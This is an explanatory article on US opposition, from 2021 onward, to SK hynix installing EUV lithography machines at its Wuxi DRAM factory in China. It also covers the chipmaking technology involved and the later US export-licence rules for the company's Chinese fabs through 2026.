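# US opposition to EUV machines at SK hynix's DRAM factory in Wuxi, China

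## DRAM, EUV machines and the Wuxi factory

In November 2021 Reuters reported that US officials did not want the South Korean memory maker SK hynix to install extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines at its factory in Wuxi, in eastern China (carried in the Taipei Times, 2021). SK hynix kept the machines in South Korea. Lee Seok-hee, then the company's chief executive, told reporters days later that equipping the home plant at Icheon came first, according to the South China Morning Post. SemiMedia's *SK hynix completes Wuxi DRAM fab upgrade, enabling advanced 1a process production* (2026) reported that by January 2026 Wuxi had nonetheless moved to a generation of chip that SK hynix had designed around EUV; the company ran the EUV steps in Korea.

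SK hynix's Wuxi factory makes DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the fast working memory of computers and phones. A DRAM cell stores one bit as electric charge on a capacitor, and a transistor controls reading and writing. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to refresh it constantly and loses its contents without power. SK hynix's other main product is NAND flash, storage memory that keeps its contents without power. In China, the company makes NAND flash at Dalian.

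### Why memory makers keep shrinking the cell

Standard DRAM chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, so profits depend heavily on what each bit costs to make. SK hynix warns investors in the prospectus for its US share listing, *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), that memory prices generally fall over time, and that its margins shrink whenever the price per bit drops faster than the cost per bit. The company cuts its cost per bit mainly by printing finer lines. A chip factory, or fab, makes hundreds of chips at once on each wafer, a thin silicon disc 300 mm across. Finer lines make the chips smaller, so more fit on each wafer.

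When SK hynix introduced its 1a generation of DRAM, it expected 25% more chips from each wafer than in the previous generation. If a finished wafer cost the same as before, each chip would cost 1/1.25, or 80%, as much. But a finished wafer costs more, because finer lines take more processing steps, which lengthen its time in the fab. A 25% rise in the cost of a finished wafer would cancel the whole saving. The share of working chips is also usually low while engineers learn a new process. Blank wafers account for only about a tenth of SK hynix's cost of sales, so the saving depends mostly on how many steps a wafer goes through in the fab and which machines perform them.

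DRAM makers call the first six generations of the current "10-nanometre class" 1x, 1y, 1z, 1a, 1b and 1c. According to the American maker Micron, which writes 1α where SK hynix writes 1a, the class covers chips with a half-pitch between 10 and 19 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). Half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, measured here in the part of the memory array that holds the transistors. Each new letter indicates only that this dimension shrank again. Companies measure it differently, so one firm's 1a need not match another's.

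### How a machine prints a layer

A chip consists of dozens of patterned layers, and the fab prints each one by a process similar to darkroom photography. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive film and puts it into a scanner, which shines light through or off a patterned mask and projects a reduced image of the pattern onto the film. A developer then washes away either the exposed or the unexposed film, depending on the chemistry. The remaining film protects the material beneath it while another machine etches the bare areas. The fab then strips the film, lays down new material and starts the next layer, which must align almost perfectly with the last. According to Micron, making a modern chip takes well over a thousand steps.

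Wavelength limits how fine the image can be. The standard formula for the smallest half-pitch is

k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. Engineers can push the factor k₁ down by tuning the mask and the illumination, though for a single exposure it cannot go below 0.25. The older method, deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, uses light of 193 nm for its finest work, with water between lens and wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. At a k₁ of 0.27 that gives about 38 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of about 13.5 nm. With an aperture of 0.33 and a k₁ of 0.32, an EUV machine gets to about 13 nm.

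One DUV exposure cannot draw the tightest lines of a 10-nanometre-class DRAM, so fabs use multiple patterning. In the version that Micron describes, the scanner prints a set of temporary lines, other machines coat the sides of those lines with a different material, and the fab then removes the original lines, leaving two thin lines in place of each thick one. Starting from 38 nm, one round of this gives about 19 nm and a second gives less than 10 nm. Each layer made this way needs extra deposition and etching steps, and each step can introduce a defect.

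EUV can draw many of these patterns in one exposure. In *SK Hynix Begins Mass Production of 4th Generation 10nm-Class DRAM*, Kim and Jung quote an industry source who compared EUV to a thinner pen that lets the fab go over the same circuit fewer times, which improves output.

EUV machines are expensive to buy and run. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors also absorb light, and only around 2% of what the source emits reaches the wafer. In 2020 a current EUV scanner exposed about 136 wafers an hour, against 296 for a DUV immersion scanner, and used about 20 times as much electricity per wafer pass. The Dutch firm ASML is the only commercial supplier, and Kim and Jung put the 2021 price at close to 200 billion won a machine. An EUV exposure is therefore worth its cost only on layers where it replaces several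 DUV exposures and the work between them.

SK hynix's own chips fit that reasoning. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart a 1a chip from a retail memory module, and its *SK hynix H5CGD8MHBD-X021 D1a EUV 24Gb DDR5 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* reports EUV at just two levels: the lowest main wiring layer and the layer of small pads on which the storage capacitors stand. The long parallel lines that address the cells, at pitches of 39.5 and 44.5 nm, are not listed, which implies that SK hynix still made them with DUV and multiple patterning. This is probably because the sidewall trick produces long parallel lines easily, while pads and irregular wiring tend to take several separate masks, so a single EUV exposure saves more there.

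### What "needs EUV" means

A source with knowledge of SK hynix's operations in China told Reuters that the company would need EUV machines within two to three years to control costs and speed up production, as newer chips became a larger part of its output. Such chips can be made without EUV, as Micron had already done.

Micron announced volume shipments of its 1α DRAM from its Taiwanese fab on 26 or 27 January 2021, depending on the time zone, about half a year before SK hynix started making 1a. Kim, Woo and Jung of the Korean newspaper Asia Economy noted at the time that Micron had used the existing 193 nm process. Micron said that EUV was not yet ready and was "not the right solution for 1α", and that it relied on multiple patterning, with heavy computation to shape the masks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Micron D1α, The Most Advanced Node Yet On DRAM* supports this account with a teardown.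 It describes a chip made with only 193 nm immersion lithography and contrasts this with Samsung's use of EUV.

Micron's 1a DRAM was competitive even though it was made with only DUV machines. Micron reported a 40% gain in density over its 1z generation, with roughly ten points coming from more efficient design and the rest from the process. SK hynix's 25% gain is in chips per wafer and starts from a different 1z, so the two figures can't be used to rank the companies.

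Micron's next generation, in 2022, also used 193 nm light, with a version of multiple patterning that the company had adapted from its NAND flash business (StatNano, 2022). Micron first used EUV in DRAM production with 1γ, the counterpart of 1c, according to TechInsights' *Micron D1γ 16 Gb DDR5 DRAM*. DUV evidently gets harder to justify with each generation, and all the large DRAM makers eventually adopted EUV, so the question in 2021 was when to switch.

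Unlike Micron, SK hynix had chosen to use EUV for 1a DRAM, and the choice was hard to reverse. A DRAM process has roughly a thousand steps, and each layer has to fit the ones above and below it. Taking EUV out of two layers requires new masks, new etching and deposition steps, new alignment work and another round of testing with customers. SK hynix could presumably have developed a DUV-only version of 1a for Wuxi, but it would then have had to run two versions of one product, and the DUV-only one would probably have been more expensive to make. Some trade reports, including one reposted on SemiWiki (2026), state that 1a DRAM requires EUV. This is true of SK hynix's process but not of the 1a generation in general.

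### The Wuxi fab

SK hynix signed an agreement with the city of Wuxi in 2004 and finished its first production line there, C2, in 2006. C2 was the company's first fab for 300 mm wafers, and SK hynix says it has played a major role in the company's growth.

The fab, C2, later ran short of cleanroom, the dust-free floor on which the machines stand. SK hynix explained in 2019 that each new generation had added process steps and brought larger equipment. More steps per wafer on the same floor means fewer wafers a month. Between June 2017 and April 2019, the company spent 950 billion won on an extension, C2F, a single-storey building 316 m long and 180 m wide. The extension added floor space, while EUV machines would ease the same shortage by reducing the number of steps, which helps explain why Reuters' source spoke of faster production as well as lower cost.

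By 2021 Wuxi made about half of SK hynix's DRAM and about 15% of the world's, which implies that SK hynix as a whole made about 30%. Market researchers' figures for the company are slightly lower. Kim and Jung cite 28.8% for the first quarter of 2021, from the research firm Omdia, and Choi, Kim and Yoo, in *SK Hynix Faces Sudden Setback in China Investment Amid US-China Conflict*, give 27.2% for the third. Half of those shares would be 14.4% and 13.6% of the world's DRAM. The gap may come from rounding or from a difference in measurement, since market shares usually count revenue while the Wuxi figures count output.

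No rival had comparable exposure. Choi and colleagues note that Samsung, the largest memory maker, made NAND flash in Xi'an but had no DRAM lines in China.

### Icheon, the ASML contract and the first 1a chips

While the Wuxi factory used DUV machines, SK hynix was building its EUV capacity in South Korea. On 1 February 2021 it completed M16, a DRAM fab at its headquarters in Icheon, south-east of Seoul. Construction took 25 months and cost 3.5 trillion won (about $3.1 billion), according to Cleanroom Technology's *SK hynix completes M16 fabrication plant in South Korea*. The building, 336 m long and 105 m high, was the company's largest production site and its first to house EUV equipment.

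Three weeks later came the order for more machines. In a regulatory filing of 24 February, SK hynix disclosed a five-year contract with ASML worth 4.75 trillion won, about $4.3 billion, with delivery by the end of December 2025, as Aju News reported. At nearly 200 billion won apiece, the money would buy at most about 24 machines. Choi and colleagues gave an expected number of between 10 and 20, which is plausible if the sum also covered installation and service, or newer and dearer models. (The sequel was much larger. In March 2026 SK hynix ordered EUV tools for 11.95 trillion won, and an analyst whom Reuters quoted expected them to go to two other Korean sites, Yongin and Cheongju.)

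SK hynix introduced EUV gradually. It first tried EUV on part of its 1y production to check that the process was stable. Kim and colleagues reported that, when M16 opened, the company planned to make 1a with EUV from the second half of the year but to apply EUV fully only at the fifth generation, 1b. The two EUV levels that TechInsights found in a 1a chip match that plan.

Mass production of 1a began in July 2021 with an 8-gigabit smartphone chip that used 20% less power than its predecessor. SK hynix (2021) said this was its first use of EUV in mass production and that it would use EUV to make all its 1a products, including, from early 2022, DDR5 memory for computers and servers. Its 1a process therefore required EUV on every wafer, but about half of its DRAM came from a fab that had no EUV machine.

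## What US officials opposed in 2021, and whether it was a ban

Three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters, for an article published on 18 November 2021, that SK hynix planned to put some of its EUV machines in its Wuxi factory. Unspecified sources familiar with the matter said US officials objected. The Taipei Times version of the article names none of those officials and mentions no order, letter or licence decision.

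The story's other claims have fewer sources. Two people briefed on chief executive Lee Seok-hee's trip to Washington in July said he had raised the issue of the machines with US officials there, so the company was evidently worried months before the story appeared. The story doesn't quote either person on how the officials responded. Only one source gave the estimate that SK hynix would need EUV within two to three years.

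A senior White House official declined to tell Reuters whether the United States would let SK hynix take EUV tools to China. According to the South China Morning Post's copy of the Reuters article, the official said only that the administration remained focused on keeping China from using US and allied technologies to develop state-of-the-art chipmaking that would help modernise its military. That statement leaves open whether a Korean company running an EUV machine in Wuxi counts as China using the technology.

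### SK hynix's replies and the date of the need

SK hynix declined to comment to Reuters, then played the matter down over the next week. On the day of the report, it said it had only just begun using EUV at home and expected "a considerable amount of time" to pass before any machine went to China, according to Kim and Cho's *US-China Conflict Hits SK Hynix's China Investment Hard*. On 22 November Lee told an industry event in Seoul that there was "a long way to go" before Wuxi got EUV. The Elec reported that he thought the stories were "thinking too much ahead". Zafar's *SK Hynix Chief Replies To Reports Of Sending EUV Chip Machines* quotes the Yonhap news agency's version of his remarks, in which he also promised to respond "wisely while cooperating with interested parties".

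Four days later a company spokesperson went further and told Yonhap that there had been no discussions about bringing EUV to China and that there was no immediate plan to do so, according to Lokmat Times' *S. Korean chipmakers face balancing act between US, China for market supremacy* (2021). Having no immediate plan is compatible with a plan for 2023 or 2024, but the denial of any discussions is much harder to reconcile with Lee's reported conversation in Washington, unless the spokesperson meant formal talks about a shipment.

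SK hynix had reasons to be vague. It was waiting for China to approve its purchase of Intel's NAND flash business, and according to Jeong's *Lee Seok-hee, President of SK Hynix, "Time Left to Introduce EUV"*, China was the last of eight jurisdictions still to decide. The company also needed American equipment for all its fabs. Lee disputed the timing but didn't deny the plan in the remarks that the Korean press quoted. Reuters' report of a plan, which cited three people, is probably right.

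The published dates for Wuxi's need differ less than they seem. The earliest, 2022 or 2023, is Kwon's estimate in *Hynix Caught in US-China Conflict Fallout... Government Embarrassed by 'Second MagnaChip' Incident*. It was based on Icheon having just started using EUV and Wuxi running one to three years behind, though that gap gives a range of 2022 to 2024. Reuters' source implied late 2023 to late 2024. Lee gave no date, but Roh Geun-chang, an analyst at HMC Investment & Securities who agreed with him, told Yonhap that EUV was "still a few years away" for the Chinese operation. Engineers have to install and test a scanner well before customers get chips from it, so delivery in 2023 and a pressing need in 2024 could be part of the same plan.

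SK hynix also had no EUV machines to spare in 2021. Yonhap put the number it had at two or three, compared with 17 to 19 at Samsung and about 40 at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The US objection therefore threatened an upgrade that SK hynix would have wanted a couple of years later, and did not interrupt any delivery that anyone had reported as imminent.

### What Tai and the Korean ministers said

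Katherine Tai, the US Trade Representative, was in Seoul that week for trade talks and gave an interview to the Korean radio broadcaster CBS, which aired it on 22 November. According to DT Next's *US restriction on SK hynix plan in China 'legitimate'*, she said she knew the technology was "highly sensitive" and that there were "legitimate concerns" about what its final destination could mean for national security. Asked whether other items might face similar limits, she said they might if national security was at stake, and added that national security could extend beyond military matters.

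Tai was a named member of the US administration defending the objection in public, so her remarks are better evidence than the anonymous briefings. But she does not announce or describe a restriction in the quoted passages, and the phrase "recent restriction" is the reporters'. She also could not grant or refuse a licence, because her office negotiates trade agreements and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, runs US export controls.

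In these accounts, neither Korea's trade minister nor its industry minister asks Washington to let the machines into Wuxi. Trade minister Yeo Han-koo met Tai on 19 November, agreed to set up new channels for talks on supply chains, and pressed her on US steel tariffs. Industry minister Moon Seung-wook, whose ministry would have had to approve any shipment from Korea, attended the same event as Lee on 22 November. ETNews quotes him promising to support private companies under the government's chip strategy.

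### Opposition, refusal and prohibition

Within days, several outlets described a ban. The Korean journalist Ji-Hoon Lee (2021), in *US sees security risks from SK Hynix capex plan in China*, wrote that the US had "banned the move". Bits&amp;Chips used "barred" in the headline of an article that cited only Reuters and Lee's remarks. Pan and Park, in *US-China tech war*, also wrote that Washington had "barred" the shipment and credited this to Reuters, which had reported only that US officials did not want the machines in China.

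There is good evidence that US officials opposed sending an EUV machine to Wuxi in November 2021, but none that a licensing authority refused an application or that a legal rule prohibited the shipment. Officials can oppose a shipment by telling a company or an allied government that they don't want it, which may work even without legal force. No outlet reported that SK hynix or ASML had applied to send an EUV machine to Wuxi, or that any government had turned them down. Kwon, writing about the licensing rules that week, treated a future application by SK hynix as possible but unlikely. The US did not explicitly exclude EUV from its permissions for the factory until 2023.

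The lack of any reported licence application is weaker evidence on the Dutch side, because the Dutch government does not discuss pending applications. Trade minister Kaag (2020) told parliament this in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, when members asked about a licence for ASML. She made a one-time exception for that case, in a confidential annex that only members could read. A Dutch application for Wuxi could therefore have been made without becoming public, though nothing suggests that one was.

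The administration was using persuasion elsewhere too. A week before the Reuters story, Bloomberg's sources said the White House had "strongly discouraged" Intel from increasing chip production in China (Ma, 2021, *US reportedly butts in to stall chip supply*).

### The two routes to Wuxi

A machine could go to Wuxi straight from the Netherlands, or SK hynix could send on one that it had already installed in Korea. Both routes required a licence, because EUV scanners are on the control list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls on goods with civilian and military uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual Use Goods and Technologies Munitions List* (2022) covers any scanner that meets one of two conditions. Either its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or it can print features of 45 nm or less by the formula

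0.35 × λ / NA

which is the half-pitch formula with k₁ fixed at 0.35. An EUV scanner meets both conditions, since its wavelength is far below 193 nm and the formula gives about 14 nm. A DUV immersion scanner meets neither. Its wavelength is exactly 193 nm, which is not shorter than 193, and the formula gives 0.35 × 193 / 1.35, or about 50 nm. The list thus drew a line between the best scanners of the older type and the ones that SK hynix wanted to add.

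The Arrangement's members write the list into their own law (the European Union does so through a common list of dual-use goods). Each government, rather than the Arrangement, then decides on the licence applications submitted to it.

The direct route needed the Dutch government's approval, and the US had already shown that it could influence that decision. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) describes the earlier case, drawing on accounts from people involved. In 2018 the Netherlands licensed ASML to sell one EUV machine, worth $150 million, to a Chinese customer. ASML never named the buyer, but press reports identified it as SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. US officials looked for a way to block the sale and held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the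 Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop it. The licence expired unused on 30 June. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, US officials gave him an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. The Dutch did not renew the licence.

Washington lobbied because it apparently had no legal means of blocking the sale itself. US rules at the time let the government require a licence for many high-tech goods shipped to China from other countries if American components made up more than 25% of their value. The Commerce Department audited an EUV machine, and according to one of Alper and colleagues' sources, it fell short of that threshold. Although this rests on one anonymous source, it fits Washington's conduct, since the US government would hardly have needed four rounds of talks if it could have issued an order. If the source is right, Zafar was mistaken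 to write of the Wuxi case that the US technology in the machines let Washington stop them. Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024) likewise attributes the end of EUV sales to US rules imposed in 2019, although the cause was the lapse of a Dutch licence. Later US rules did cover certain ASML machines with American components, which angered Dutch politicians, as Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China* describes.

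A government can stop a shipment for years by not deciding on it, and even the Chinese buyer seems never to have received a formal refusal. ASML had a new application pending in January 2020, and Kaag's letter shows that a parliamentary committee was still asking about a licence that September. In July 2021, the month of Lee's trip to Washington, the Wall Street Journal reported that the Netherlands was "withholding" the licence and that the Biden administration had asked it to keep restricting sales. EU-Digest reproduces the passage.

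The Korean route offered less room for delay. Kwon reports that South Korea's Foreign Trade Act required the industry ministry to rule on an application within 15 days. The US had no formal vote in that decision, and the 25% rule would have given it no more control over a machine leaving Korea than over one leaving the Netherlands. But Korean chipmakers depended on equipment from American and European suppliers, and people in government and industry feared that upgrading Wuxi against US wishes would provoke worse retaliation. They had also recently seen the US block the sale of MagnaChip, a chip company, to Chinese investors, and the Korean government had not approved that sale.

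An application would have forced Seoul to choose between one of its largest exporters and its main ally within about two weeks. An industry official told Kwon that SK hynix knew that just applying would send a signal and might do the company more damage later. This probably explains why nobody reported a refusal, since SK hynix had good reason not to apply.

### The case for keeping the machines out, and the replies

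Dan Hutcheson, chief executive of the market research firm VLSIresearch, made the security argument to Reuters: "Anyone who puts an EUV tool in China gives China the capacity." He expected the same rules to apply to every chip factory in the country, whether foreign or Chinese owned, but Roh thought diplomacy could still settle the matter because SK hynix is not a Chinese company.

SK hynix's ownership matters a good deal in ordinary times. The company would decide what the machine printed and who bought the chips, and a Chinese phone maker could buy the same memory made in Icheon. In Wuxi, however, China has jurisdiction over the building and the people who work in it. Hutcheson's claim about capacity therefore depends on his next one, that China "could always seize it" and that nobody could know where a machine would go afterwards.

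The best reply to the fear of seizure is that an EUV scanner does not run for long without ASML's support. NL Times' *ASML can remotely disable chip machines* (2024) cites Bloomberg sources who said that the machines need regular servicing and updates, and that ASML could use the same channel to shut them down remotely. In discussions about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, ASML assured Dutch officials that it could do this. Secret removal is also implausible because the most advanced EUV systems weigh 180 tonnes, are as large as a school bus and need continuing maintenance by ASML's own staff, according to the company's comments in Techzine's *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China* (2026).

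So a seized machine would be a poor production tool, but it would still be worth taking apart. ASML says that it has never shipped an EUV machine, or any component specially designed for one, to China, so a scanner in Wuxi would have been the first that Chinese engineers could examine there. Shutting it down remotely would not prevent them from doing so. In February 2024, the Dutch trade minister Geoffrey van Leeuwen wrote that China was seeking foreign expertise, including Dutch expertise in lithography, to make its military development self-sufficient, according to Sterling's report for Reuters. Local staff would also learn something from routine work on the machine, though not nearly enough to build one.

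Another industry official suggested to Kwon that, to get around the problem, SK hynix could promise that it alone would use the machines and would then scrap them or return them to the Netherlands. This would address resale and the disposal of old equipment, but it would not help much against seizure, because the promise would come from SK hynix, and a Chinese government willing to take the machines could also stop them from leaving. Regular inspections by ASML staff, who would be on site anyway, might have made the offer more convincing, but no outlet reported that SK hynix or Seoul ever made the offer to Washington.

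The last step in the argument is military use. Van Leeuwen wrote that chips made with ASML's tools can go into "high value weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction". This argument is fairly weak for Wuxi's DRAM, a standard part that SK hynix and its rivals sell all over the world, and neither Tai nor the White House official pointed to a Wuxi chip in a Chinese weapon. It is stronger for the EUV scanner, because chipmakers also use EUV to make advanced processors. The US campaign of 2018 and 2019 had been about processors.

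There is also a case for making no exceptions. *Moolenaar Urges US Engagement with the Netherlands to Close Export Control Loopholes* (2026), from the US House Select Committee on China, summarises a letter in which its chair, John Moolenaar, called the halt to EUV shipments "the single most important chokepoint" in the technology contest between the two countries. If the aim is to have no EUV machine in China, a machine at a friendly company's factory there would also defeat it. An exception for SK hynix would also have made it harder for the Dutch to keep withholding a licence from SMIC.

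Some observers suspected commercial motives. Clarke noted in *SK Hynix caught up in US-China geopolitics* that the US had its own DRAM maker, Micron, "ready to benefit". Micron stood to gain, but that is weak evidence of a commercial motive, because two administrations had already opposed, on security grounds, the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese buyer.

ASML objected, telling Reuters that export controls were a "valid tool" for governments but that overusing them could limit the capacity needed to meet demand and worsen the chip shortage of the time. The company had an obvious interest in selling machines. Wuxi did make enough of the world's DRAM that trouble there would have affected everyone who bought memory, but keeping EUV out did not stop the fab from using its existing DUV machines, and a scanner that stayed in Icheon would still make DRAM. The restriction would mainly hurt SK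 hynix, which would have to modernise half its output some other way while Samsung and Micron installed EUV at sites without such a restriction.

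## US permissions for the factory from 2022 to 2026

Almost eleven months after the Reuters story, the United States tightened its legal control over the ordinary equipment that the Wuxi fab bought from American suppliers. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced licence requirements for equipment, parts and other items going to factories in China that make advanced chips. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defined "advanced" as a half-pitch of 18 nm or less for DRAM, 128 or more layers for NAND flash, and certain transistor designs at 16 or 14 nm and below for processors and other logic chips.

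The threshold is based on the chips a factory makes, so even an ordinary etching machine or a spare part could need a licence if it was going to a fab that made DRAM at or below 18 nm. Wuxi's 10-nanometre-class DRAM almost certainly fell within that limit. From 12 October, BIS also required US persons to have a licence to help such a fab develop or produce chips. This affected the American engineers who install and repair machines.

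BIS planned to review applications for Chinese-owned fabs with a "presumption of denial" and to decide case by case on applications for fabs owned by multinationals. Dan Hutcheson's 2021 prediction that every owner would face the same rules was wrong for ordinary equipment.

### The one-year authorization

Even with a favourable case-by-case review, Wuxi would have had to wait for approval of routine shipments. Within days, BIS sent SK hynix a letter that removed that requirement for a year. According to a company statement quoted in The Korea Times (2022), SK hynix, its suppliers and its business partners could continue activities "necessary to maintain current production" in China without further licences. Asia Business Daily reported that the exemption covered all of SK hynix's plants in China. These included the NAND factory at Dalian, which Intel was still running because it was selling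 the business in two stages.

SK hynix described the permission in two ways that don't quite match. It said the permission let it maintain current production, which suggests spare parts and replacements, but it also said it had approval to bring in what it needed for the "development and production" of DRAM, which could include newer generations. Bloomberg wrote that the waiver let SK hynix and Samsung maintain "or potentially expand" their factories. The difference probably mattered little that year, since demand for memory had collapsed and SK hynix was about to halve its investment in response. The company didn't mention EUV in either description, and a permission to maintain current production would hardly have covered a kind of machine Wuxi had never had.

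The end date worried SK hynix. Later in October its chief marketing officer, Kevin Noh, told analysts that if Wuxi became too difficult to operate, the company "might have to sell off the fab or move the equipment to Korea". He called this an "extreme situation" and one of several scenarios, according to Bloomberg's *Korea's Hynix Warns US Curbs Could Shut Giant China Chip Plant* (2022). According to Pan's *SK Hynix executive says Korean chip maker may sell China fab*, this was the first time the company had raised the possibility of ending production in China. SK hynix told Pan's newspaper the same day that it had never mentioned any plan to leave China.

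Selling the factory and moving its equipment both looked impractical. The US rules also cover transfers of goods inside China, so a Chinese buyer would probably have needed an American licence to take over the American machines, with a presumption of denial. To move the equipment, SK hynix would have had to find cleanroom space in Korea for about half of its DRAM output, and it would have lost production in the meantime. Noh's remark is better evidence of how much the fab depended on a steady supply of American parts and machines than of any plan to leave.

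### Validated End-User status and the EUV exception

A year later BIS gave the Wuxi factory a permission with no end date. It announced the change on 13 October 2023 and published the rule four days later. The rule expanded the list of goods covered by the factory's Validated End-User (VEU) status, which lets suppliers ship listed items to a named site without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS had created the programme in 2007, and SK hynix's Chinese subsidiary had been on the list since October 2010, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

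The new entry in the Federal Register (2023) covers "All items subject to the Export Administration Regulations, except 'extreme ultraviolet' ('EUV') equipment". It also excludes parts, components, software and technology "specially designed" for that equipment. The permission applies to items needed to develop or produce DRAM at one address in Wuxi. BIS also exempted the fab from the 2022 restrictions on shipments to advanced factories and on help from US persons.

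The entry did not limit how many machines SK hynix could import or which generation of DRAM it could make with them, so the company could add capacity and move to finer chips in Wuxi as long as it did not use EUV there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Issues Rule to Strengthen National Security Partnership* (2023) describes the conditions SK hynix had to accept in return. VEU companies may use the goods only for civil purposes. They must get US approval of their customers in advance, follow rules for protecting the technology and keep records that officials can review. The status was open-ended, but it could be withdrawn by a committee from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, which decides who joins or leaves the list.

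The reasons officials gave were mostly about South Korea. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, spoke of a close partnership and secure supply chains, "particularly for memory chips". These officials wanted Korean fabs in China to keep running, but without EUV.

This exception made the objection that anonymous officials had voiced in 2021 part of a published rule. BIS had left EUV equipment out of a general permission but had not banned it. A supplier would have to apply for an individual licence, which BIS could in principle have granted, though SK hynix must have thought that unlikely.

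The exception also applied only to goods that US export rules already covered. If an EUV scanner still had too little American content to fall under those rules, the Dutch or Korean government would have decided whether it could be shipped to Wuxi, as before. But American-made parts, software and know-how for the scanner would still have needed a US licence, and ASML would probably have had trouble keeping the scanner running without them.

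Samsung received an almost identical entry for its factory in Xi'an, with the same exception for EUV. That factory makes NAND flash, which memory makers produce without EUV, so the exception can't have been a response to any pressing plan by Samsung. It looks more like a general position against EUV machines in China. Hutcheson's prediction that a friendly owner would make no difference therefore held up for EUV.

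The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) corrected the rule on 8 November 2023 because it had left out the word "therefor" after "technology" in SK hynix's entry. The word means "for that" and ties the excluded parts and software to EUV equipment. Without it, a strict reader could have taken the exception to cover specially designed parts for any DRAM machine, which would have removed much of the permission. BIS's *Existing Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2023) also deleted a second entry for Wuxi that a merger of two SK hynix subsidiaries had made redundant.

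### Revocation and the annual licences

The open-ended permission lasted a little over two years. On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), now under the Trump administration, announced that it would end VEU status for the Korean-owned fabs. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), the rule BIS published on 2 September, removed three entries: SK hynix's in Wuxi, Samsung's in Xi'an and one for Dalian that was still in Intel's name. It gave the companies 120 days, until 31 December, to obtain licences instead.

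The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called the status a "Biden-era loophole" in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). The agency argued that a few foreign companies could send American technology to China without licences, while no US-owned fab had that privilege. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge, objected especially to loopholes that "put U.S. companies at a competitive disadvantage".

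The word "loophole" doesn't fit well, because four departments had reviewed the permission and BIS had published it. The programme was also much older than the Biden administration, although that administration widened it in 2023. It may not have been unfair to American owners either, since the entry in Intel's name suggests that they could get VEU status too. Kessler's statement still matters for interpreting the policy, because in it the responsible official openly gave a commercial reason for tightening the US position on Wuxi in 2025, whereas in 2021 there was only weak evidence that commercial interests lay behind that position.

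South Korea's industry ministry responded that it had stressed to Washington how much the global chip supply depended on stable production at the Korean companies' Chinese plants. BIS accepted part of that case, saying it intended to license what the former VEU companies needed to operate their existing fabs, but not what they would need to "expand capacity or upgrade technology".

BIS made this distinction in its announcement but not in the revocation rule, which deletes the three entries and so makes the ordinary licence requirements apply again. BIS has told companies how it intends to use its discretion, but it can change its mind without writing a new rule. Companies therefore have something to negotiate over, but little to rely on when they plan an investment that takes years to pay off.

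BIS estimated that the revocation would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year, which at 29.7 minutes each would take 495 hours. That is trivial for companies of this size. The estimate leaves out the wait for a licence and the risk of refusal, which are the main burdens.

In practice the US replaced VEU status with annual licences, which let suppliers ship certain equipment and technology up to set quantities. *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구* (Kwon, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the 2026 licence for Dalian in December 2025 and limited the quantities. SK hynix must estimate its fabs' needs a year ahead, and an unexpected breakdown or a change of process could use up the allowance.

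The new policy against upgrades does not name EUV, but it also rules out EUV in Wuxi, since a first EUV scanner there would be an upgrade on any definition. The policy reaches well beyond EUV, because BIS would not intend to license American equipment for another upgrade like Wuxi's move to 1a.

The licences for 2027 were still under negotiation in early November 2026, according to *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (Nam, 2026). This was not yet a sign of trouble, because the Dalian licence for 2026 had arrived only in December 2025.

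### The empty cleanroom at Dalian

SK hynix's 2026 request for Dalian fell somewhere between operating a fab, such as replacing a worn-out pump, and expanding it, such as putting up a new building. The company finished a second production building there, Mod B, in 2023. Memory prices were then in a slump, and it never fully equipped the building, according to TechSpot's *SK hynix reportedly offers to build a NAND fab in the US* (2026). Once NAND became scarce and prices rose, SK hynix wanted to fill the remaining space. Kwon notes that Dalian uses machines from the American suppliers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA, so the plan needed US licences.

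SK hynix could offer investment in the United States in return. Its American subsidiary Solidigm, which sells storage drives, was considering spending about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, in upstate New York, and the total could eventually have reached about $100 billion. On 14 October Reuters reported that Solidigm had made an American factory conditional on the Dalian approval. More output in China would help pay for the American construction and would supply customers until the new plants opened.

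SK hynix told Reuters that it was installing equipment in Mod B in close consultation with the US government and with its approval, and that it was not trying to increase capacity. According to Nam, the reasoning was that the machines would go into an existing cleanroom, so the company would not be building a new facility.

The people familiar with the talks described the plan differently, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). They said the company needed to increase production in China and develop more sophisticated NAND there to raise money for the American plants and stay competitive.

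Washington has the stronger argument about what the words mean. Chipmakers normally measure a fab's capacity by the number of wafers it can process in a month, and installing machines in an empty hall raises that number whether the hall is new or three years old. The offer to New York also made sense only if Dalian produced and earned more. Developing more sophisticated NAND would count as a technology upgrade, which BIS had also said it did not intend to license.

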